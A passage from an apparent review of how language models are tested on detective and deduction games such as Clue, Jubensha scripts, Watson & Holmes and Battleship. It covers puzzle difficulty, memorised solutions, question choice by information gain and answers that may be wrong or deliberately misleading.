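Lin, Le Bras and colleagues also measure difficulty by counting how often a standard solver runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack. Two puzzles of the same size can differ a lot on this measure. An ordinary line-up would score zero however large it was, because each fact only rules suspects out. To make a whodunit hard in this sense, a designer would need clues that relate suspects to one another, such as "the culprit stood next to somebody in a red hat", or witnesses who may be wrong.

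Puzzles of the same size from different generators can also differ in difficulty. Bruun and Smart found that o3-mini solved 42% of their open-sandwich puzzles with four objects and five attributes, while it had scored 88% on the group of ZebraLogic puzzles that includes this size. The red herrings in their puzzles lower the score by only about 15 points, so removing them would raise it to about 57%. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, possibly their wider range of clue types, although Bruun and Smart attribute all of it to the red herrings.

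A third approach is to compute how many steps perfect play would take. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* for KUMO, a set of elimination games much like whodunits. In one of them, the candidates are diseases, the player chooses which medical tests to run, and a guidebook explains which results rule out which diseases. The easy setting has 4 candidates and 6 tests, and the hard setting has 12 candidates and 16 tests. The tests rule out different numbers of candidates, so the program searches possible sequences of tests for the one with the lowest average number of steps. The average was 3.9 steps on easy games and 6.7 on hard ones. The same method would work for a whodunit whose attributes are too uneven or too closely linked for the simple formulas.

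### Fresh games and stale settings

Random generation makes it very unlikely that a model saw the answer to a game in training. Twelve WhoDunitEnv attributes allow 6,144 different suspects, and there are nearly 10^38 ways to line up ten of them. The game also picks the culprit at random, so knowing how detective stories usually end doesn't help. But if researchers publish a fixed set of games and keep reusing it, later models can learn the answers.

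Fresh games also do not stop a developer from training on the generator. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system that trained on 10,000 new zebra puzzles in each of 40 rounds and then faced 1,000 more from the same program. Even if no test puzzle was a repeat, the system had practised that kind of puzzle a great deal, so a separate test on ZebraLogic measures whether the skill transfers. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained two small models on perfect play in medical games. These models did well on other medical games but performed close to chance in a fantasy setting, and training on easy games did not prepare them for hard ones. A whodunit test could guard against this by changing the attributes, the wording and the size of the line-up as well as the culprit.

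Even with new games, a fixed difficulty setting stops being informative once the best models win nearly every game. The ZebraLogic results from early 2025 show how much the setting matters. The figures are the percentage of puzzles solved, by size of the search space.

| Model | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | 10^10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
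| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are almost level on the smallest puzzles and differ clearly only on the largest. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B differ clearly only on the smallest and are almost level on the largest. Much stronger models have appeared since, so sizes that separated the leaders in 2025 may now be too easy. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) compares two models of different designs, LLaDA and LLaMA. As with o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the gap was smallest on the smallest puzzles, where LLaDA led by 19 points, compared with between 46 and 59 on the rest.

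To deal with this, Fan and colleagues discarded games that their trial models won more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, and set five levels of difficulty for each game they kept. From the easiest level to the hardest, Gemini-3.1-pro's success rate fell from 81% to 68% and GPT-5.4's from 61% to 41%. Such a filter suits the models that the designers tried, and the games it keeps may be too easy for later models. A line-up program can then generate harder games, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones unless the earlier models play the new games too.

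## Deduction from rules and from stories

A player in a line-up can use a fact at once and then forget it. For example, if the culprit wears a green hat, everyone in a red one is ruled out. Much of the evidence in Clue is vaguer, such as "that player holds at least one of these three cards", and may become useful only when another fact turns up several rounds later. Deduction in such a game means keeping the candidate set correct over many turns, by crossing out every solution that the evidence excludes and none that it allows. Failing to cross out a wrong solution only delays the player, but crossing out the true one usually loses the game unless the player notices the mistake.

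### One turn of Clue

In a six-player game of Clue, each player gets three of the 18 cards that are not in the envelope. A player who holds one suspect, one weapon and one room can cross those out, which cuts the 324 possible solutions (6 suspects × 6 weapons × 9 rooms) to 5 × 5 × 8 = 200.

Ansell and Toney-Wails illustrate the rules with a turn in which Player 1 suggests Mrs. White, the Kitchen and the Rope. Player 2 has none of these cards and passes. Player 3 has the Rope and shows it to Player 1 alone. That ends the turn, so Players 4, 5 and 6 do not have to respond. Suppose that Players 1, 4 and 5 each started with 200 possible solutions, and that Player 4 holds the Kitchen.

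| Player | What the player learns about Player 3's cards | Solutions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1, who asked | Player 3 has the Rope | 160 |
| 4, who holds the Kitchen | Player 3 has Mrs. White or the Rope | 192 |
| 5, who holds none of the three | Player 3 has Mrs. White, the Kitchen or the Rope | 199 |

Player 1 can cross out every solution that includes the Rope. Player 4 knows only that Mrs. White and the Rope can't both be in the envelope, which excludes eight solutions, one for each room still possible. Player 5 can exclude just one solution, the one Player 1 suggested. Player 3 learns nothing new about the envelope, but now knows that Player 1 has seen the Rope. Everybody also learns that Player 2 has none of the three cards.

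The onlookers' clue can become useful later. Suppose Player 6 shows Mrs. White to Player 4 a few rounds after that. Player 3 must then have the Rope, so Player 4 can cross out both cards and has 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 solutions left. If Player 4 had forgotten the earlier turn, it would have 160. A long game produces dozens of these partial clues, and a good player has to recheck the old ones whenever it sees a new card.

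### Small models at Clue

In their first study, from March 2026, Ansell and Toney-Wails had six agents play a text version of the game without the board or dice. Three agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. After six games, they replaced one agent of each kind with a version that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on 50 logic puzzles for schoolchildren with step-by-step solutions. They then ran 12 more games.

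On every turn, the program listed for the agents the cards still possible in each category, and the instructions explained how to deduce, including the step that Player 4 took above. Even with this help, only four accusations in the 18 games were fully correct, all in the first six games. The table covers the other 12 games.

| Model | Correct deductions per game | False deductions per game | Solution cards named correctly, out of 3 |
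|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.1 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 13.1 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9.1 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, fine-tuned | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.83 |

A player who ignored the whole game and guessed among the cards outside its own hand would get about 0.53 of the three right on average. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini made the most correct deductions of any model, and its accusations were barely better than that guess. (The published results credit the ordinary GPT-4o-mini with five "wins" in these 12 games, but a win here means finishing first in a ranking of players who had all failed.)

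This result looks even stranger because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini came close to identifying all 18 cards outside the envelope, and did so sooner than any other model. A player who has actually identified all 18 knows the solution, which is the three remaining cards.

The false deductions probably explain it. In this game, a deduction is a claim that another player holds a card, which removes that card from the possible solution. If the card is in the envelope, the agent has ruled out part of the answer. Later prompts also leave deduced cards off the list of unknown ones, so an early mistake can mislead the agent for the rest of the game. An agent that has correctly placed 18 cards and wrongly placed the other three has no candidates left and no way to tell which three are wrong.

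Ansell and Toney-Wails conclude that the precision of reasoning matters more than its volume, but their figures do not quite show that. Between 19% and 24% of each model's deductions were false, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had the lowest share. The number of false deductions fits the four models' scores better than the share does. Even a fairly reliable reasoner will eventually go wrong if it makes enough deductions. If 80% of deductions are right and the errors are independent, ten in a row will all be right only 11% of the time.

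Gemini-2.5-Flash's agents sometimes wrote that the game state was impossible, or that they must have misunderstood the rules. GPT-4o-mini's agents never did. Ansell and Toney-Wails suspect that this concern with contradictions held Gemini back, but a good detective should notice a contradiction when an earlier deduction was false. The agents' weakness was that they did not then find and withdraw the false deduction.

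The study is weaker evidence about training. Fifty puzzles is very few, and it is unclear how much the models improved at the puzzles themselves. Ansell and Toney-Wails report 82% and 87% accuracy on ten held-out puzzles, which can't be the share of puzzles solved, and they give no score from before training. Before fine-tuning, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed to answer in the required format about eight times per game, compared with three afterwards, so some of its improvement may be in following instructions.

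### A table that does the deducing

The obvious remedy is to let a program keep track of the cards. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, September 2026) gave agents a table with a row for each of the 21 cards and a column for each of the six players and the envelope. Each entry is yes, no or maybe. When a player passes, the program enters "no" for that player beside all three suggested cards. When a player shows a card that the agent can't see, the program records that this player has at least one of the three. Once only one suspect, one weapon and one room are left, a field called "accusation_ready" gives the solution.

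They ran six games without the table, six in which every agent had it, and six in which one agent of each model had it and the other four did not. Accusation accuracy is the share of the three solution cards that a player named correctly, not the share of games won. A guess based on a player's own hand scores about 0.18.

| Games | Model | Accusation accuracy | False deductions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
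| Nobody has the table | GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Nobody has the table | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| Everybody has it | GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| Everybody has it | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Mixed, agents without it | GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 1.9 |
| Mixed, agents without it | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| Mixed, agents with it | GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| Mixed, agents with it | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.00 | 0.2 |

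Without the table, no player in six games found the whole solution. When everybody had it, 34 of 36 players did.

Once the table shows that an accusation is ready, the model only has to copy three names. Before that point, the model still chooses what to suggest and which card to show, but the program does nearly all the deduction. The score of 0.96 therefore reflects the program and the model together. GPT-4o-mini still made 1.7 false deductions per game even when given the correct answers, but these hardly affected its accusations.

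The agents did not always copy the answer promptly either. When every agent had the table, games ended an average of 11 turns after GPT-4o-mini first received the signal and 8 turns after Gemini-2.5-Flash did. A round has six turns, so a typical agent had at least one chance to win and used it to gather more evidence. Ansell and Toney-Wails describe this as avoiding risk, but an accusation carries no risk once the table shows the answer.

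In the mixed games, agents without the table were right about 90% of the time, although they made nearly as many false deductions as before. They are unlikely to have worked out the solution by themselves. Ansell and Toney-Wails think the agents with the table made more informative suggestions, which helped everybody. If somebody suggests the true solution, everybody sees that no player can show a card, and the others can then try that combination without having deduced anything. Players can also accuse after somebody else has won, so those who accuse late have seen more of this public evidence. In a game with shared information, a player's accuracy can't be taken as a measure of how well that player deduces.

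Because the table supplies the memory, the inferences and the answer, the experiment can't show which of these the models lacked. Ansell and Toney-Wails suggest comparing it with summaries of the game or with tables that the models write themselves. Tables written by the models would be especially useful, because a program could check every entry against the real cards and find the turn on which the model made its first mistake. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 17 models in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everybody's cards except their own. In one setting, the game engine lists what each hidden card could still be, and in another, the model has to keep track of this itself.

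Both Clue studies tested only small models, well behind the best of 2026. Fan and colleagues tested newer models on games that require a player to combine evidence over many turns, but those games have different rules. Whether a frontier model still needs the table in Clue is an open question that an inexpensive experiment could answer.

### Clues in prose

In a mystery told as a story, the clues are statements, timelines and motives instead of cards. The Jubensha agents that Wu and colleagues built in 2023 had to answer questions such as who made a thumping noise in a ventilation duct. In her script, Dr. Ling hears the noise at 23:00, on her way to kill Boss Yang. In another script, Secretary Wen is leaving through the duct at that time. Neither script is enough alone, but together they suggest that Wen made the noise. Wu and colleagues wrote 56 such questions for four games. They counted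 how often an agent chose the right answer and how often it also gave the right reason. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doubled or nearly tripled both figures.

Many failures in these games began before any deduction. Agents correctly answered about 77% of factual questions about their own scripts. Even with the best memory and checking tools, they correctly answered 50% of questions about the other players' scripts, which they could learn about only through conversation. Agents that could read every script gave the best answers to the harder questions.

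*WhodunitBench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning in 50 professionally written mysteries step by step. In one, the evidence suggests that somebody shot the victim from five metres outside a window. Geometry shows that the gun would have been 3.5 metres above the ground. Nobody is that tall, so the shot did not come from outside, which clears the character who was standing there. A step in Clue follows from the rules, but this argument also needs common sense about what is likely, since a shooter on a ladder could have fired from that height.

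The strongest model tested, GPT-4V, answered 94% of questions about long scripts correctly, so reading was not its main difficulty. It got 57% on multiple-choice questions about the reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. Of those questions, 59% needed only one step. When it had to explain the murderer's motive and method in its own words, it scored 25 out of 100.

GPT-4V also won only 25% of full games when playing the innocent suspects against a very simple murderer. The murderer searched its script for an answer to each question, said "I don't know" if it found nothing, and confessed if somebody suspected it and the search confirmed its guilt. A group that questioned it sensibly should have needed little deduction. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect both interaction and reasoning, and suggest giving agents the key clues directly to separate the two.

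*MIRAGE* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on eight scripts of between 3,000 and 62,000 words. Its measures include the share of clues that a model uncovers and a victory score, which gives full credit if the real culprit tops the vote and partial credit if the culprit comes second or lower. GPT-4o uncovered 36% of the clues and had a victory score of 47. Qwen-2-7B, a much smaller model, uncovered 19% but scored 52, so finding more clues evidently did not guarantee a better verdict. In a run of 100 rounds with Qwen-2-7B, the agents found many clues early but were slow to find the ones that pointed to the culprit.

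Cai and colleagues also made culprits reveal their guilt, but the trust scores of the four models playing innocent characters changed by less than four points out of 100. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and they seem to have had trouble using even a confession.

### Models against people

The best evidence about stronger models comes from *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), which turned 11 cases from a detective board game into a test for one player. A case has an introduction and about 15 locations, each with a short text, and averages 2,900 words. The player visits the locations in any order and answers the same few questions after the introduction and after every visit. The 11 cases have 37 questions in all.

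Another model, GPT-4.1, grades each answer from 0 (nothing right) to 3 (complete). It matched a human marker's grade 87% of the time, and human markers agreed with one another 89% of the time. The overall score is the average of the grade at the end of the case and the mean grade over all its stages, so solving the case early raises it. Even a perfect detective could not score 3, because the first few texts rarely contain enough evidence. Taking the best score anyone achieved on each question gives about 2.45.

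Five computer science students at University College London played the same cases. They earned an hourly wage, and the best player on each case received double.

| Player | Grade at the end | Mean grade over the case | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 2.46 | 1.81 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5 | 2.41 | 1.79 | 2.10 |
| Best student | 2.30 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.86 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Average student | 1.83 | 1.02 | 1.43 |
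| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.68 | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 would beat 98% of people like these students. The sample was only five students and 37 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 100%. For GPT-4.1 the estimate is 53%, but the interval runs from 0% to 91%, which is too wide to tell us much. The students may also have performed below their ability. Those who took longer did better, and Leelawat and Griffin suspect that the prize for first place discouraged players who thought they had no chance of winning.

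GPT-5's lead over the best student came mostly from the early stages. The gap was 0.50 over the whole case but only 0.11 at the end, which is within the uncertainty of about 0.17 on a model's score. GPT-5 was already ahead after the introduction, especially on questions that called for generalizing from past experience, and Leelawat and Griffin describe its early answers as bold leaps from several slight hints. Making such leaps is a real skill, but a different one from keeping a candidate set correct. The detective fiction in the model's training data may have helped, since a reader who knows the genre can often guess the ending from the opening scene.

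Longer cases hurt the models' performance more than the students', although the longest case had only about 4,000 words. This was true of both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but the evidence for GPT-5 was weaker.

GPT-4o mini tied for last place among the models that Leelawat and Griffin tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored three times as high and came close to the average student, yet did no better than GPT-4o mini in the first Clue study. Its formatting errors may have hurt its performance in Clue, or the game may require a kind of careful record-keeping that short detective stories do not.

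The newest model in the comparison is GPT-5, from August 2025. Leelawat and Griffin expected the best models to reach the maximum score by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same rate. The benchmark therefore probably does little now to separate the leading models, though it can still rank small ones.

### When the model already knows who did it

A story that is available online may be in a model's training data, along with its solution. The Watson & Holmes cases are relatively safe from this because the publisher sells them only on paper. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, collected their Jubensha games from the internet.

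The problem is worst for famous books. In WHODUNIT, a test that Gupta published in 2025, a model reads a published mystery and has to name the culprit. The mysteries include stories by Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. Leelawat and Griffin report that GPT-4o named the right culprit in about 84% of the stories. Replacing the characters' names lowered its score by only one to three points.

Leelawat and Griffin take this drop as a sign that the model had seen the books, and warn that new names may not be enough to disguise the stories. The drop may be small because GPT-4o worked out most of the solutions from the text, or because it still recognized the plots. A story about a spectral hound on a moor is easy to recognize whatever the characters are called, and a model that recognizes it can look for the character who plays the murderer's part.

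A stronger check would be to change the solution by rewriting the decisive clues to point to another character and leaving the rest of the book alone. A model that follows the evidence should then change its answer, while one that has memorized the original should still name the original culprit. This takes much more work than swapping names, because a good mystery spreads its clues over many chapters.

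Asking for evidence also helps. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) points out that most mystery tests score only the conclusion, and argues for making models select the sentences that support it. Wu and colleagues took an early step in this direction by separately counting answers with the right reason. When evidence is required, a model that remembers the culprit can't get full marks for the name alone, though it may still be able to find the supporting passages.

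### Writing new mysteries

New stories avoid the problem of memorized solutions, but they are expensive to write and to run. Zhong and colleagues consider it impractical to have people write good murder mysteries in large numbers, and the script for each character in WhodunitBench often exceeds 5,000 words. The expense keeps tests small, so their results are uncertain, as the wide intervals for the 11 Watson & Holmes cases show.

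Zhong and colleagues had language models write the mysteries instead. One agent drafts an outline, another writes each character's account of the day, and a third looks for problems such as conflicts in the timeline. Other agents add clues and questions. The system produced 34 scripts, and the researchers trained two small models on these scripts and on material written by people.

They then tested the models on human-written mysteries. The smaller model's accuracy at naming the murderer rose from 20% to 35%, and the larger one's from 26% to 37%. The smaller model reached 34% when trained only on the generated scripts and 32% when trained only on the human material. Generated mysteries therefore seem useful for training. This doesn't show that they are good enough to serve as tests, because a flaw that does little harm in training can penalize correct reasoning in a test.

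One of the generated scripts shows how this could happen. Chloe, a teaching assistant, murders a professor in his office. In her own account, she walked there at around 5:30 and hit him with a bookend during an argument. The janitor puts her arrival at about the same time. But Dr. Reyes, who works next door, heard a thump from the professor's office at 5:20 or 5:25, followed by silence. A detective who takes that as the moment of death would clear Chloe and would probably suspect Reyes, who had a motive and was alone in the next room.

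The thump could be a deliberate false trail, or the times could be imprecise, since every witness says "around" or "maybe". Either way, a reader could make a reasonable case against the wrong person. In Clue, a program can prove that exactly one solution fits all the cards, but in a story the author decides what happened, and the evidence may support more than one account.

The risk grows when a model makes up the evidence during play. The detective cases in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* begin with a short description of the crime, and a language model then improvises the scene and the witnesses for up to 20 steps. The model could easily add a detail that fits an innocent suspect as well as the culprit.

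Grading a detective's explanation as well as the culprit it names gives some credit for good reasoning that leads to a different answer, but the grade then depends partly on a judge's opinion. Zhong and colleagues compared the average grade from three language models with human grades for accounts of the crime and found a rank correlation of 0.71. That is high enough to separate strong explanations from weak ones, but too low to rank two models whose scores are close.

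Designers can check for ambiguous mysteries before using them by giving several careful people the complete script without the solution. They could then drop or repair any mystery on which those readers disagree, because a mystery with no agreed answer can't measure deduction. This check would add to the cost of each story.

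## Choosing what to ask, whom to ask and when to accuse

A success rate doesn't show whether a player failed because of poor questions or poor deduction, so many researchers also estimate how useful each question was when the player asked it. They usually measure this by expected information gain, the average number of bits by which its answer would reduce uncertainty about the culprit.

### Why an even split is best

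Suppose that the remaining suspects are equally likely, that every answer is true, and that the answer would be yes for a share p of them. A yes then provides log₂(1/p) bits and a no provides log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the expected gain:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no event, which measures how uncertain the answer is before anybody gives it.

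In the painting theft, A had four candidates left after crossing out the red hats. Asking about glasses splits them two and two, which gives 1 bit of information. Asking whether the culprit is Hale splits them one and three. A yes gives 2 bits but comes only a quarter of the time, and a no gives 0.42, so the average is 0.81. Less likely answers give more information, but the average is highest when the two answers are equally likely.

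A question that splits the suspects 60–40 still yields 0.97 bits, so a player loses little by asking a question that divides them only roughly in half. The player loses far more by asking about one name in a long list, which yields only 0.08 bits when there are a hundred suspects.

### One suspect or all ten

In the asymmetric version of WhoDunitEnv, Accuser knows the culprit's appearance but not the appearance of each of the ten suspects. Suppose the culprit wears a brown hat, and each innocent suspect has a 50% chance of wearing one. If Accuser asks whether suspect 4 wears a brown hat, the answer is certain to be yes if suspect 4 is the culprit, and has a 50% chance of being yes otherwise. The overall chance of a yes is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

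That is a nearly even split, but most of the uncertainty is about suspect 4's hat rather than the culprit's identity. A yes raises the probability that suspect 4 is guilty only from 10% to 18%, and a no rules out one suspect of ten. The information gained about the culprit is the uncertainty about the answer, H(0.55), minus the uncertainty that would remain if Accuser already knew who the culprit was. Nine times out of ten the culprit is somebody else, and a full bit remains because suspect 4's hat could be either color. If suspect 4 is the culprit, none remains. The question is therefore worth H(0.55) − 0.9, or about 0.09 bits.

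A list of everyone with a brown hat contains the culprit and, on average, half of the nine innocents. Averaged over all possible lists, this provides 0.92 bits of information, ten times as much for the same two turns.

If Accuser does ask about individuals, it should usually stay with a suspect who has matched so far. After a yes about suspect 4's hat, a question about another of suspect 4's attributes is worth 0.16 bits, compared with 0.08 for a question about a new suspect. So although questions about individuals reveal little, Beth's habit of checking one suspect attribute by attribute was a reasonable way to ask them. By turn 11, though, only suspect 3 was left, so further questions would have added no information if Alex's messages were reliable.

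### Answers that may be wrong

Alex's messages were not reliable, which changes the value of every question. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, whatever the true answer is. Grand and colleagues give the expected gain as:

H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

The first term is the uncertainty about what the other player will say, and the second is the part of that uncertainty caused by mistakes. A question that splits the possibilities evenly gives 1 bit of information when e is 0, 0.53 bits when e is 0.1 and 0.19 bits when e is 0.25. When e is 0.5, no question gives any information because the answers are random.

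A player who allows for mistakes also can't rule anybody out. Each suspect who fits the answer gets a weight of 1 − e, and each of the others gets a weight of e, where e is the chance that an answer is wrong. If A hears that the culprit has no glasses and thinks that one answer in ten is wrong, Grant and Hale rise to 45% each, while Eady and Frost fall to 5% each. Because nobody falls to zero, later answers can correct a false one.

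Language models can make many such mistakes. Grand and colleagues tested 15 models on 931 yes/no questions that people had asked in a version of the game Battleship. People had answered 92.5% of them correctly. GPT-4o got 68% right when it answered directly and 89% when it reasoned step by step and wrote a short program to compute the answer. If its errors were random, the best possible question would yield about 0.09 bits of information at 68% accuracy and 0.49 bits at 89%. Better questions alone could therefore have added at most about 0.09 bits per question, while the more accurate answers raised the limit by about 0.4 bits.

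Repeating a question to check the answer also becomes useful. When e is 0.1, repeating an even question after the first reply yields 0.21 bits, compared with 0.53 for a new even question. The 0.21 figure assumes that errors in the two replies are independent, but a model that misread its table once may misread it the same way again or repeat its earlier answer.

### Answers meant to mislead

Random errors are easier to handle than a liar who chooses when to lie. The Rényi–Ulam problem is to find how many yes/no questions are needed to guarantee identifying a hidden item when the person answering may lie a limited number of times. With eight suspects and at most one lie, it takes six questions, twice as many as without lies.

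Fewer than six questions can't work. With n yes/no questions, each suspect could produce n + 1 different records of answers, because the lie could be any one of the n answers or there could be no lie. No two suspects can share a record, so the questioner needs 8(n + 1) different records, but only 2^n are possible. Five questions allow 32 records when the questioner needs 48, while six allow 64 when it needs 56.

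In the painting theft, six questions are also enough. A can ask about the hat, the glasses and the coat, and then three questions that each combine two of these, such as whether the culprit has a green hat or glasses but not both. Any two suspects then differ in at least three of the six answers, so a single lie can't make one suspect look like another.

A liar can do more harm than random errors at the same rate because it chooses when to lie. Suppose A asks each of the three attribute questions three times and goes with the majority, and that two of the nine answers are false. If the false answers fall at random, both land on the same attribute a quarter of the time and make that majority wrong. Otherwise every majority is right. A liar puts both on the same attribute, so A accuses the wrong suspect every time. If a liar may falsify a third of all answers, A can never be certain of the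 culprit among three or more suspects, however many questions it asks. Random errors at that rate only slow A down, since a question that splits the suspects evenly still gives 0.08 bits of information.

Most adversarial whodunits don't limit the number of lies. If everybody were truthful, asking one of five suspects "Did you do it?" would provide 0.72 bits of information. But a murderer who wants to escape says no, as an innocent person does, so the answer provides none. A question is useful when a guilty suspect's answer is likely to differ from an innocent one's, or to conflict with something the detective can check.

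*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) shows that an opponent can hinder a questioner without lying. In its adversarial form of Twenty Questions, the opponent must answer truthfully but chooses the hidden item to make the search as long as possible. If any question is allowed, the questioner's best defense is to split the remaining items evenly each time, which takes exactly k questions for 2^k items.

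The questioner may need to be unpredictable if an opponent chooses the culprit. Suppose there are three suspects and each question tests whether one of them is guilty. If the questioner always starts with the same suspect, an opponent who knows this can choose a different culprit, so the questioner needs two questions. A questioner who picks the first suspect at random identifies the culprit with the first question a third of the time, and so needs 1.67 questions on average, whoever the culprit is.

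Cui and colleagues had language models propose questions and used a game-solving program to decide how to randomize among them. With GPT-4.1 and 100 diseases, this method took 12.2 questions in the worst case. A method that maximizes information gain, assuming every item is equally likely, took 13, and simply asking the model for its next question took 16.8. The first two methods took a similar number of questions on average.

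Halving the items perfectly each time would take only 6.6 questions, so having good questions available mattered more than choosing well among them. When told to split the items evenly, the models sometimes asked whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M. Such a question is efficient, but few patients could answer it about an undiagnosed disease.

### Useless questions in Battleship

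Battleship players also have to choose when to ask and when to commit, although the game has no culprit. Grand and colleagues hid four ships on a board of 64 squares. One player, the Captain, could ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The other, the Spotter, saw the whole board and answered the questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three models then played as Captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as Spotter.

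They also tested models that had help from a program. The model proposed up to ten questions, and the program estimated each question's expected information gain by working out its answer on a sample of boards that fit the evidence so far, then asked the question with the highest estimate. The program assumed that one answer in ten was wrong, which limited the expected gain from any question to 0.53 bits. In some games, the program also chose where to fire.

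| Captain | Useless questions | Average gain, in bits | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8% | 0.35 | 8.2 | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.5% | 0.24 | 14.9 | 0.37 |
| with computed questions | 0.2% | 0.47 | 14.8 | 0.39 |
| with computed questions and shots | 0.1% | 0.48 | 13.9 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.30 | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| with computed questions | 1.2% | 0.48 | 14.3 | 0.47 |
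| with computed questions and shots | 0.3% | 0.50 | 11.6 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 0.47 | 8.0 | 0.72 |

A question is useless, with an expected gain of zero, when the Captain could already have worked out the answer. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect game scores 1.

Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o wasted about one question in six, which people and GPT-5 almost never did. Correcting this barely changed the two models' scores. When a program chose its questions, GPT-4o gained more information per question than people did but still played worse, because it didn't turn the answers into good shots. Most of the improvement came when the program also chose the shots.

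A Battleship program that asked no questions and always fired at the likeliest square scored 0.61, about the same as people. Human pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, but the score evidently depends at least as much on using evidence as on asking for it.

GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the program, which suggests that it was already choosing questions and shots well. When the program also decided whether to ask or shoot, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in two thirds of simulated matches. Its 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $144 for GPT-5.

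### The same method in Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with their enlarged version of Guess Who?, which has 100 characters and allows eight questions and one guess. They ran 60 games with each setup.

| Setup | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 62% |
| Computed questions | 45% | 73% |
| Computed guess | 55% | 67% |
| Both | 72% | 90% |

A comparison like this separates skill at asking questions from skill at deduction better than a single success rate does. Llama-4-Scout gained more from help with the final guess than from better questions, so it had often failed to use what it had learned. The reverse was true for GPT-4o, although with 60 games per setup, a difference of a few points could be chance.

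Useless questions were rare here. Llama-4-Scout asked them 0.6% of the time and GPT-4o never did. When a list of characters has visible attributes, it is easy to think of a question that rules somebody out but harder to find one that rules out half. A test that counted only repeated or pointless questions would have missed this weakness.

### Interrogating five suspects

In the detective cases of AR-Bench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, a model starts with the victim, the weapon and short introductions to the five suspects. It then asks one suspect one question in each of 25 rounds. The murderer had a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon, while each innocent suspect lacked at least one of these. In one published case, a suspect who knows nothing about the crime has instructions to create confusion and look guilty.

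Identifying one of five suspects takes 2.3 bits of information, so 25 questions would be enough even if each provided only a tenth of a bit. These are the results on 100 cases, where a random guess is right 20% of the time.

| Model | Murderer identified |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% |
| QwQ-32B | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 19% |
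| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12% |

With 100 cases, each figure could be off by up to about ten points either way, so GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance. Undergraduates did substantially better than GPT-4o on the benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues also wrote key questions for each case and checked how many could be answered from the conversation so far. GPT-4o had enough information to answer 23% of them after five rounds, 41% after ten and 51% after 25. Extending the interrogation to 100 rounds helped Llama-3.1-70B little in the detective cases. The models often asked vague questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" But in a case that GPT-4o solved, it asked a suspect whether she had touched or moved the candlestick used as the murder weapon. She said she might have knocked against it during a heated discussion.

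The researchers then gave the same transcripts to different models and asked each to name the murderer. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 47% of cases when it read Llama-3.1-405B's interrogations and 31% when it read its own. All five models that read the 405B model's interrogations, including GPT-4o, scored between 44% and 52%. This suggests that Llama-3.1-8B did worse on its own mainly because it asked worse questions.

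Llama-3.1-8B overlooked important evidence in 61% of its failures and misunderstood the timeline in 10%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 31%. Timeline errors include asking about irrelevant hours, so even this category mixes poor questions with poor reasoning.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better questioning. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that had uncovered new key facts in other cases from the same generator. Its accuracy doubled to 62%, but the share of key questions that could be answered from its conversations fell from 43% to 35%. The model may have learned to ask about the few facts that matter most, or to recognize a pattern in how the generator writes murderers.

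### Whom to ask

With several suspects, a question that is very useful to ask one can be useless to ask another. Its usefulness depends on whether the suspect knows the answer and how the answer would change if they were guilty.

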